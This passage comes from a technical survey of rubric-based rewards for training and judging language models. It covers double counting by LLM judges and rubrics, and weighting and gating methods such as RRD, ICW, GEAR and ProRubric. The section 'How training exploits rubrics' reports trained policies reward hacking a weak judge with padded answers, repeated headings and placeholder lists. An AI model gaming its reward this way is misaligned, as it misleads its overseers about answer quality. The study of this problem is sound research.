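If a rubric gives one point each for correctness, completeness and style, and the judge's scores for them always match, it gives three points for one impression, even if the developer thinks of the criteria as separate. Anyone who reads a rubric's verdicts as independent evidence may likewise be counting one judgment several times.

Correctness and completeness may really rise together, so a high correlation between their scores doesn't prove that the judge is confusing the criteria. Human raters also let a general impression affect separate marks, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli found this effect when AI judges gave all their marks for an essay in one call, but found no credible evidence that it was stronger than in trained human raters.

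More recent judges may do better. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely each of two judges' scores on four criteria agreed, where 1 would mean that the criteria always got the same score. The averages were 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, close to the figure for human experts. Feuer and colleagues tested much older judges, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, but they also used a different task, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the models.

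A common precaution against halo effects is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does. This halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's test. Feuer and colleagues found that it changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of models the same, so it may not be enough. A developer can also test the judge directly by changing one thing in an answer. If naming the wrong valve in otherwise identical boiler instructions lowers the clarity score as well as the correctness score, the reward penalizes the same mistake twice.

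## Rubrics that say the same thing more than once

Even a judge that scores each criterion independently will reward an outcome twice if the rubric lists it twice. Developers use rubrics mainly for tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If all K criteria have equal weights and m of them state the same requirement, that requirement determines m/K of the reward.

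Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on RubricHub-Medical, which has about 30 criteria per question on average and up to 67. One of its rubrics has 16 criteria for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. One criterion is for giving the usual range, 1 to 4 years, and two are for giving the peak, at ages 2 to 3. Three are for saying that older children seldom get the injury, and four are for giving the anatomical reasons, one of them only for the phrase "ligament laxity". With equal weights, the usual range would be worth 6 percent of the reward, while the anatomy, which the question doesn't mention, would be worth 25 percent.

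### Why generated rubrics repeat themselves

Language models write most of these rubrics, usually a new one for each prompt, and their instructions encourage long lists. The system in *Many Voices, One Reward* has one model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role adds three to seven criteria without seeing what the others wrote. The instructions tell the expert, the researcher and the linguist to check whether an answer expresses a suitable level of certainty, so the combined list is likely to include this criterion three times.

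Repetition can also come from splitting criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, describe recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). A model writes a first list of criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad and prompts the model for two narrower ones that keep its critical information. On one benchmark, this increased the average list from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

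The process stops only after RRD has rejected 15 proposals as repetitive or misleading. By then the model has used up the obvious points, and some of the accepted criteria repeat others. For example, in a rubric for a sales email about website speed, criteria 21 and 22 both reward saying that a faster site ranks higher in search results. Criteria 24 and 25 both reward tailoring the email to the recipient's type of business.

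### A weaker answer with a higher score

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give a case in which overlapping criteria change the ranking of two answers. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. The other is less informative but scores higher when the criteria are weighted equally, because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria.

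Suppose a rubric has five criteria, with one for benefits, one for drawbacks, and three differently worded ones for a recommendation. One answer gives benefits and drawbacks but no recommendation, so it meets two criteria and scores 0.40. A second answer gives only a recommendation, so it meets three and scores 0.60. Replacing the three recommendation criteria with one would reverse the order, with 0.67 for the first answer and 0.33 for the second.

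### Finding the repeats

The simplest remedy is to delete criteria that repeat another word for word, as *Many Voices, One Reward* does. This takes little effort and never deletes a distinct requirement, but it would leave all three versions of the recommendation in place because their wording differs.

RRD instead uses a language model to check whether a proposed criterion overlaps with one already on the list. The model should count them as overlapping if one includes the other, or if the existing criterion covers at least 70 percent of the new one's meaning. It should also treat "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" as the same, which would catch many pairs that reward an outcome and penalize its opposite. The rule is sensible, but the model applies it unevenly. Besides the repeats in the email rubric, a rubric for an essay about monkeys kept two criteria about how monkeys support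 biodiversity through interactions with other species, and two about their influence on visual art, music and dance.

Software can also compare criteria by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists are, with 1 for identical. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) calculated a redundancy score by averaging this similarity over all pairs that reached 0.8. They then damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, such as deleting criteria or making them vague. The score responded only when they added duplicates. This is encouraging, though deliberate duplicates may be easier to find than accidental ones. Because the score is an average, it can also be the same for a rubric with one repeated pair as for a rubric with ten.

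Yang, Guo and colleagues use a lower threshold of 0.62, because at 0.60 the software often grouped criteria that shared only a topic. At 0.62 it still makes mistakes in both directions. In the elbow rubric, it put the two criteria about the peak at ages 2 to 3 in different groups. In a rubric about rolling a die, it grouped a criterion about multiples of 5 with one about odd numbers, although an answer could easily get one right and the other wrong.

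Asking a model to inspect the whole rubric is not obviously better. Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the damaged rubrics along with the originals and asked what, if anything, was wrong with each. The model was right 56.7 percent of the time and recognized only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the type of damage in 75.0 percent of cases, but it compared each damaged rubric with its original, which a developer with a faulty rubric wouldn't have.

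### How much do RRD's weights add?

After filtering, RRD uses whitening to give less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. As with the coding reward, this corrects only part of the double counting.

Shen and colleagues tested how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers when it used different rubrics. The pairs came from JudgeBench, in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong, and from PPE, in which people have compared the answers.

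| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, the full method beats having no rubric by 17.7 points. The criteria account for 14.4 of these and the whitened weights for 3.3. On PPE, the criteria add 4.1 points and the weights 2.5.

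Much of the 14.4-point gain probably comes from the sample answers. In the main test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each supplied four. When only GPT-4o supplied them, RRD with equal weights scored 57.4 percent, barely above the 55.6 percent without a rubric. When only Gemini did, it scored 66.6 percent. A rubric writer who has seen another strong model's solution can require the facts in that solution. This helps a lot on questions with a correct answer, but it has little to do with removing repetition.

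The 3.3 points include more than the effect of overlap. Weights that a model chose without using any correlations add 2.4 points, and whitening adds another 0.9, or about three of the 350 pairs.

Ties may explain part of the gain from both kinds of weights. The rubrics written from the prompt alone scored 42.9 percent, worse than guessing, probably because two answers often meet the same number of criteria and the test counts a tie as an error. Almost any unequal weights would break most of those ties, whether or not they correct for overlapping criteria.

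Longer lists give somewhat better evidence about overlap. When Shen and colleagues let RRD continue until it had rejected 20 proposals instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0 to 66.3 percent, while accuracy with whitened weights hardly changed, from 73.3 to 73.1 percent. We would expect this if the later criteria mostly repeat earlier ones. But accuracy with equal weights was also lower at 10 rejections (67.4 percent), so some of the difference may be due to chance.

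Their theory treats each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. For m criteria of equal quality, the chance that the weighted vote picks the wrong answer is at most

exp(−mμ² ÷ (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

where μ is how strongly a criterion's verdicts favor the better answer on average, σ is the size of its errors and ρ is the correlation between errors. The expression m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] is the effective number from the section on reward models. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 criteria are worth only about 3 independent ones, although each enters the sum with its own weight.

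### An independent test of the weights

Yang, Pan and colleagues tested RRD's weights separately from the rest of the method. They gave every weighting method the same criteria and the same verdicts, so that only the weights differed, and counted a tie as half right. Breaking ties at random therefore gains nothing on average. The last column shows their own method, importance-aware criteria weighting (ICW):

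| Benchmark | Equal weights | RRD's whitened weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

RRD's weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 points and by 1.7 on average. The gain on JudgeBench is 1.0 points, compared with 3.3 in the original test, but the rubrics and the judge were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, whitened weights seem to give a small, real improvement.

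RRD's weights also helped in training. Yang, Pan and colleagues trained three small models with each set of weights and evaluated them on five measures of answer quality. RRD's weights beat equal weights in 13 of the 15 comparisons. ICW's weights beat both in all 15, but GPT-4.1 both chose those weights and judged the final answers, which may have favored ICW.

### Comparing criteria in pairs

ICW assumes that a model can pick the more important of two criteria, even if it can't reliably assign weights to a whole list. It prompts the model with each pair twice, once in each order, and accepts a preference only if the two replies agree. If both replies favor criterion i over criterion j, ICW records that i should have α times the weight of j, where α is a fixed ratio such as 2. Otherwise it records a ratio of 1.

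These ratios form a table, and ICW takes its weights from the table's principal eigenvector, a standard way to find weights that fit all the comparisons as well as possible. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, A beats C, and α is 2. No weights can make all three ratios exactly 2, because A would have to be worth both two and four times as much as C. The eigenvector gives A, B and C weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, which keeps their order. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for example because C beats A, the model compares every pair again with its earlier reasons in view.

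When the model compared all the pairs in a single reply instead of separately, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3 to 75.8 percent, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. Separate comparisons require many questions. A rubric with 20 criteria needs 380, or 760 if ICW has to repeat them, but ICW does this only once per prompt, however many answers the policy writes.

ICW handles overlap with an instruction to rank a duplicate below a specific requirement that appears only once. In the example about longer hours, the criteria for benefits and drawbacks should therefore each rank above all three versions of the recommendation. With α = 2, the weights are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 : 1 : 1. For whitening, the table below assumes that the three versions always get the same verdict and that the other criteria are unrelated.

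| Method | Answer with benefits and drawbacks | Answer with only a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Whitened weights | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| ICW with α = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| One criterion for the recommendation | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Both methods rank the better answer first, but neither fully removes the overlap, because the three versions of the same requirement together still outweigh either benefits or drawbacks. ICW would give the requirements equal total weight only if α were 3, the number of versions. At that α, a requirement stated twice would get too little weight and one stated five times would get too much. Yang, Pan and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark, but ICW beat RRD's weights on average over four benchmarks at every α of 2 or more that they tried.

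The instruction can also go wrong when the repeated requirement is the most important one. If the user mainly wanted a recommendation, every version of that requirement would still lose points as a duplicate. Merging the three versions before asking how important the requirement is would avoid this. ICW's gains come from both better judgments of importance and less double counting, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

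### Does repetition show what matters?

One example in *Many Voices, One Reward* lends some support to its argument that agreement between roles can signal importance. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The nine criteria shown carry 25 points in total. One gives 3 points for admitting that covering every company is impractical, and another gives 3 for admitting that the request is too broad, so a single sentence can earn 6. That may be about right, since nobody could answer the question in full.

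But counting mentions is a poor way to arrive at that number, because the roles already rate each criterion from 1 to 3 for importance. If three roles raise the same point and each rates it 3, it gets 9 points, so its importance counts twice, in the ratings and in the number of mentions.

Agreement among the five roles would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but one model plays them all. As with reward models that share their errors, five similar opinions may provide little more evidence than one. Some of the agreement also arises because three of the roles have instructions to look at how certain an answer sounds.

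The rule for deleting duplicates doesn't fit the argument either. The system deletes one copy when two roles write exactly the same sentence, which is the clearest agreement possible, but keeps both versions when they word the same requirement differently. A requirement's weight therefore depends partly on chance differences in wording.

The main evidence for keeping similar criteria is an experiment in which a language model merged them. Accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points on one benchmark and by 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench. But besides merging similar criteria, the model had to delete both criteria in any contradictory pair and keep no more than 20 overall. Five roles can produce 35 criteria, so the limit could remove many distinct requirements. Shorter lists also produce more ties, which count as errors on the first benchmark.

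A fairer test would merge only restatements, then compare giving each merged criterion the sum of the original weights with giving it the weight of a single copy. If the sum did better, repetition would be useful evidence of importance. A developer could then use that evidence openly by counting how many roles raise a requirement, deciding how much the count should matter, and weighting a single criterion accordingly.

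### Reading verdicts as evidence

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum altogether. They treat a rubric like an exam, in which each question provides evidence about one underlying ability. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), assumes that an answer of quality z meets criterion j with probability

P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. The discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. A small network estimates both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps adjusting as training produces new verdicts. The reward is the quality that best explains an answer's passes and failures, after allowing for the fact that extreme qualities are rare.

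Across four datasets, a model trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained with GRPO on the usual weighted share. On the hardest medical and science criteria, the gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 points. RRT can also save money by judging only the criteria predicted to be most informative. With half as many verdicts, it came within 0.1 points of GRPO using all of them. These figures come from one training run per method, and they count a repeated criterion each time the rubric lists it.

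RRT doesn't correct for repetition, because it assumes that once an answer's quality is known, one verdict gives no further information about another. A restatement breaks this assumption, since an answer that passes one version will almost certainly pass the other. RRT treats the second pass as new evidence and raises its estimate of quality again, although repeated evidence shouldn't change the estimate. In the example about longer hours, if all five criteria have the same difficulty and discrimination, the answer with three passes still beats the one with two.

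Choosing the most informative criteria doesn't prevent this repetition. The formula for how informative a criterion is uses its difficulty, its discrimination and the current estimate of quality, but doesn't account for whether the judge has already marked a similar one. After choosing one version of the recommendation criterion, RRT could well choose another.

More basically, the criteria may not measure a single quality. RRT ignores the points that the rubric's author assigned, because they express how much a criterion should count, not how much it reveals about the quality being measured. That makes sense when 20 criteria are all imperfect signs of a good explanation, but less sense for boiler instructions, where a developer who gives 3 points for correctness and 2 for clarity is stating how much each is worth.

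### How training exploits rubrics

A policy trained on a rubric for long enough can learn to satisfy the judge without improving its answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they gave the models questions from other benchmarks and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers.

For the largest model, both judges' scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench-Hard rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72 percent. On the science benchmark ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question hit the length limit.

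Padding raises scores partly because most criteria reward an answer for including something. In the elbow and email rubrics, 43 of the 46 criteria do this, and only three reward brevity or focus. The user had asked for the email to be as short as possible. RRD's first list included a 100-word limit, but the final list of 30 has only a vague criterion about concise language. With equal weights, an extra sentence about search rankings can gain 2/30 of the reward by meeting both criteria on that subject, and lose only 1/30 if it makes the email too long. Without the duplicate criterion, the gain and the loss would be equal.

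Most of the exploitation seems to come from wrong verdicts. At step 600, GPT-4o mini passed 89.5 percent of the science criteria, and the stronger judge rejected nearly half of those passes. Removing duplicates wouldn't stop a judge from accepting an empty heading as a comparison of two theories, but it would limit how many times the heading earns points.

### Dropping similar criteria together

As a remedy, Yang, Guo and colleagues leave out a random share of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. This works less well when several criteria test for the same thing. If there are three such criteria and each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5 percent of the time. Their second method, Block Dropout, groups similar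 criteria and drops each group as a unit, which raises that chance to 50 percent.

Neither method changes the criteria's relative weights on average. Leaving out half the criteria at random halves each criterion's average contribution before the training program divides by the standard deviation, so a requirement stated three times still counts three times as much as one stated once. If the explanation in *Rubric Dropout* is right, the benefit comes from making the reward for any one trick less dependable.

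The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model. All rows except the first are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the methods with dropout leave out about half the criteria:

| | ResearchQA | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Peak without dropout | 67.5% | 31.2% |
| Late in training, without dropout | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| Dropping criteria separately | 57.4% | 30.1% |
| Dropping similar criteria together | 58.9% | 30.9% |

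Dropping criteria separately recovered 7.0 of the 17.1 points lost on ResearchQA, and grouping them recovered another 1.5. On HealthBench-Hard, dropping them separately gained about 2.0 points, and grouping them added about 0.8. Grouping added 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both benchmarks.

The 2.8-point gain is doubtful. It comes from the second of two pairs of runs with a medium-sized model on medical questions, where grouping scored 25.9 percent and separate dropping 23.1 percent. In the first pair, grouping did worse, scoring 25.1 percent against 26.2 percent. The two runs with separate dropping differ from each other by 3.1 points, more than any of the gains from grouping. The other five comparisons all favor grouping, but each rests on a single pair of runs.

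The experiment still comes closest to measuring how much overlap contributes to exploitation, and it suggests a point or two out of a loss that can exceed 20. That estimate could be too low, because the software missed some restatements and grouping doesn't correct the weights. It could also be too high, because dropping groups removes more of the variation in the reward, so some of the gain may come from stronger dropout. Researchers could measure the effect directly by training one model on the original rubrics and another on the same rubrics with each requirement stated once, using the same judge for both.

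## Rubric criteria that depend on one another

Even if the rubric stated each requirement only once, an answer could still get points it didn't deserve. For example, the boiler answer that cites the manual but misreads it still gets 2 points for the citation. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues study this kind of unearned credit, which arises when a criterion adds to the reward although the condition that would justify the points is absent. A penalty can also apply when the condition that would justify it is absent.

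The judge's verdicts may all be correct, since the answer does cite the manual. The error comes from adding them up as if each criterion's value didn't depend on whether the others were met. GEAR, a method by Lv and colleagues, records which criteria depend on which and lowers a criterion's score when something it depends on is missing.

### How GEAR discounts a criterion

Before training, a language model reads each question and its rubric and draws links between criteria. Each link runs from a parent criterion to a child criterion whose points depend on it. The links are the same for every answer to that question. The table shows the three kinds of link, with examples from the instructions for medical rubrics:

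| Link | Parent | Child | Share of the child's score kept if the parent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | Explains that the patient's potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) | 0 |

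The judge gives each criterion i a score pᵢ from 0 to 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. GEAR then works down the graph from parents to children and computes an adjusted score:

qᵢ = pᵢ × Πⱼ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

The product covers all parents j of criterion i, and λⱼᵢ is the share in the last column of the table. A criterion with no parents keeps its original score. The reward is the usual weighted sum with q in place of p.

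Suppose an answer scores 0.1 for explaining that the potassium level is normal and 0.9 for concluding that low potassium isn't the cause. The link is a strong prerequisite, so the conclusion's adjusted score is

0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.25

A weak link would have left it at 0.58, and an activation link at 0.09.

The pregnancy example in the table shows how linking criteria can do harm. If the parent criterion is whether the answer mentions the pregnancy, an answer that ignores it scores 0 on the parent. The formula then cancels the penalty for recommending the unsafe drug, even though ignoring the pregnancy makes the answer worse. The parent should instead be whether the patient is pregnant, which doesn't depend on the answer.

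### Does the graph improve answers?

Lv and colleagues trained the same models with different ways of combining the scores. Under hard gating, a child earns nothing unless its parents pass. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HealthBench-500, a set of 500 medical questions, and on average over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Reward | HealthBench-500 | Average of three benchmarks |
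|---|---|---|
| Flat weighted sum | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 64.0 |
| GEAR with randomly rearranged links | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 72.6 |

A Llama model of similar size gave the same order, and the differences are large compared with the variation between training runs. Linking criteria at random didn't help, so the gain depends on which criteria GEAR connects.

HealthBench's official score is a flat weighted sum, yet training on GEAR's reward produced a higher official score than training on the flat sum did. With GPT-4.1 grading under the official rules, the scores were 61.5 and 55.2, averaged over the two models. One likely reason is that a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers during training. If it passes a conclusion but fails the fact that the conclusion depends on, one of those verdicts is probably wrong. GEAR discounts the conclusion, so the policy has less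 to gain from the mistake.

Hard gating may do badly because it rounds an uncertain parent score to a pass or a fail. In one test, Lv and colleagues made the links much stricter, so that a strong link kept only 0.0016 of the child's score and a weak one 0.13. The average fell to 68.0, still above the flat sum and 4 points above hard gating.

A developer can get part of the benefit without a graph. Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the text of the child criterion (for example, "explains that the potassium level is normal and concludes that low potassium isn't the cause") and then used a flat sum. This raised the average from 66.4 to 69.9, an increase of more than half of GEAR's gain.

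### How much unearned credit remains

To measure unearned credit directly, Lv and colleagues looked at links where the judge passed the child but failed the parent. The child's points on these links averaged 9.2 percent of the maximum reward under the flat sum and 0.3 percent under GEAR, a reduction of 96.5 percent.

This figure mainly confirms that the formula works as intended, since the test uses the same links and verdicts as GEAR. In a sample of 300 cases that people had labeled, the cut was about 88 percent.

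GEAR also removes a lot of credit that answers have earned. Where the judge passed both parent and child, the child kept only 27 percent of its score on average, compared with 19 percent under hard gating. The formula keeps at least half of a criterion's score if its only parent scores at least 0.5 and has no parents of its own, so an average of 27 percent means that many criteria were losing credit through other links. In the cases that people had labeled, GEAR kept 65 percent and hard gating 23 percent.

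The links seem fairly good. Two people checked 180 of them and found that 91.7 percent were valid, and that GEAR had chosen the right type for 87.3 percent of those. They didn't check for links that the model had missed.

### Unearned credit and double credit

When a parent criterion's adjusted score is 1, GEAR's formula leaves the child's score unchanged, and both criteria earn their full weight. Suppose a developer makes the criterion for correct steps the parent of the criterion for citing the boiler manual, with a strong link. An answer that cites the manual but gets the steps wrong now earns 0.4 points for the citation instead of 2. But a correct answer that cites the manual still earns 5 points, while a correct answer written from memory earns 3, so the reward still counts correctness twice.

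To prevent both, a developer would also have to net out the parent, as accountants subtract the flour from the baker's output. Say the explanation of the potassium level is worth 3 points and the conclusion 5, and that the 5 is meant to be the value of a well-explained conclusion. The conclusion then adds only 2 points to the explanation:

| The answer contains | Flat sum | GEAR | GEAR with the conclusion's weight cut to 2 |
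|---|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the conclusion | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 5 |

GEAR's link changes the middle row, but correcting the last row requires netting out. The link sets how much the conclusion is worth without the explanation. The amount to subtract depends on how much of the explanation's value the 5 points already include. If the 5 points are already an increment, like the stage rewards for code, there is nothing to subtract.

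A rubric seldom records which of the three types of link its author meant. HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics average almost 11 links each, so netting out would take about 55,000 judgments. Choosing a number for each link would probably be harder than choosing its type.

An answer also doesn't use up an explanation the way baking uses up flour. Suppose the same explanation supports a second conclusion, also worth 5 with the explanation included. Counting only the two conclusions, as an accountant counts only final goods, would give 10 and count the explanation twice. The developer has to subtract the explanation's value of 3 from each conclusion and then add it once, which gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

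### Criteria that must hold together

Another way to handle dependence is to put related criteria in a group that earns its points only if the answer meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests this on medical questions. The study measures coverage, which is the score on criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness, which is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. The results are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs:

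| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

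Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7. The study's own method, ProRubric, did about as well. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the group's points.

Grouping changes which improvements are worth making. If the criteria in a group hold independently, making one of them more likely raises the expected reward in proportion to

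(the group's share of the total weight) × (the probability that the rest of the group holds)

Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, three of them in one group. In a flat sum, meeting any one criterion adds 0.10. Meeting one of the grouped criteria instead adds an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.24 if each of the other two is met 90 percent of the time, but only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01 if each is met 20 percent of the time. A policy therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion in a group whose other criteria it usually fails. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested edits to the original model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3.

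In the row with new weights, duplicates (11.3 percent of criteria) and formatting criteria counted for nothing, while critical criteria counted three times as much. Appropriateness didn't recover at all. Because several weights changed at once, this doesn't isolate the effect of removing duplicates, but it suggests that repetition did little to cause the decline.

Grouping criteria doesn't remove double counting either, because each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. If "a beginner can follow it" and "the answer does not confuse the reader" form one group, that group is worth 4 points, so clarity still outweighs correctness, which is worth 3. If the judge instead gives a single score for the whole list, the criteria have no fixed weights. The judge may then ignore a repeated criterion or give it extra importance, and a developer would find it hard to know which.

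None of these methods fully restored appropriateness to its original level. Group scores are still added together, so a longer answer can still earn more, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the original model's. In science, grouping and whole-list scoring each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

### When one failure cancels all credit

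Some failures should leave an answer with no credit. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt for writing rubrics that defines a criterion as essential if its "omission invalidates the response". A weighted sum can't represent this, because an answer that fails an essential criterion still gets credit for the others it meets.

Multiplication can. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests that could lead to harm. The reward is

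R = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A detailed answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 earns nothing if it is seriously unsafe, and 0.45 if its safety is 0.5. A refusal that offers useful, safe alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so it earns 0.6 and beats both.

Overlap has a different effect when scores are multiplied together. If the judge also lowers the helpfulness score because an answer is unsafe, safety counts twice, and a safety score of 0.5 can multiply the reward by 0.25. Counting a pass-or-fail criterion twice changes nothing if both copies get the same verdict, because 0 and 1 stay the same when squared.

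*CARE* (2026) uses pass-or-fail vetoes of this kind. It multiplies the whole rubric score by the verdict on each criterion that guards against reward hacking, so a single violation gives a reward of zero. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about images. If a response commits a listed "pitfall", such as describing something that isn't in the picture, it loses credit for both its final answer and the rubric. A judge call that fails for technical reasons doesn't count as a violation.

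This veto makes a pitfall matter far more than its weight suggests. The model that writes the rubrics gives pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2 and useful criteria up to 5, but in training any pitfall cancels the credit from all the other criteria. If the model's prompt had explained this, it might have listed fewer pitfalls.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a rule that makes repeated criteria matter again. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise it is the weighted sum. If a rubric states one essential requirement twice, an answer that partly meets it gets no reward because it has two partly met criteria. The same answer would have kept most of its reward if the rubric had stated the requirement once.

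Other vetoes are narrower. In *RUBAS* (2026), breaking a strict rule is penalized only in the part of the rubric that contains it. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives 0.5 for a safe answer and another 0.5 if it is also useful, but nothing for a useful answer that is unsafe. The two rewards are increments, like those for a program that runs and then passes its tests, so a safe and useful answer gets 1 without double counting.

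### Partial credit or gates

The strictest gate is an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. With an accurate judge, it can't cause double counting, because repeating a criterion doesn't change which answers meet them all. But it ignores the developer's weights. The two boiler answers, one correct but unclear and the other clear but wrong, would both get 0, although the developer prefers the correct one.

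Merging criteria into one pass-or-fail check can also leave a policy with little to learn from. *Rubric-Grounded RL* points out that such a check has only two reward levels, while a rubric can reward an answer for meeting one more criterion. Suppose a policy meets each of 20 criteria 80 percent of the time, independently. Only 1.2 percent of its answers then meet all 20. In 91 percent of groups of eight answers, all eight fail, so the policy learns nothing from those groups. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical rubric into a single unit, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards. Appropriateness was about the same as with several units, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

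Even so, all-or-nothing rewards can work well. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models to follow detailed instructions, an all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward based on the share of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mix of the two. The paper attributes this to the fact that such benchmarks also require an answer to meet every instruction. HealthBench gives partial credit, which may be one reason hard gating did worse there. A user who asks for a 100-word summary in French can't do much with a 100-word summary in German, whereas a patient can benefit from medical advice that leaves out a detail.

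The judge's errors also matter more when criteria are vetoes. If a judge wrongly fails each of ten veto criteria 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 40 percent of faultless answers get no reward. In a flat sum of ten equal criteria, the same errors would reduce a faultless answer's reward by 5 percent on average. Repeating a veto criterion adds another chance of a false failure if the judge scores the copies separately.

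A gate can also be partial. GEAR's partial discounts did much better than hard gating, and giving ProRubric's groups partial credit on a four-level scale lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 36.3. The important change in that study seems to have been that criteria no longer earned points separately, rather than that groups had to be perfect. Hard gates make most sense for a few failures that a judge can recognize reliably and that make the rest of the answer worthless.

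Sending a householder to the wrong valve may be one of these. If the boiler rubric gave points for clarity only when the steps were correct, the clear but wrong answer would earn 0 and the correct but unclear one 3, even with clarity listed twice. But counting clarity twice would still distort the choice between correct answers. Suppose a safety warning is worth 3 points. A correct answer with the warning but in dense jargon earns 6. A correct, clear answer without the warning should earn 5, but it earns 7 when clarity is counted twice.

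## Rewriting one rubric by the accountants' rules

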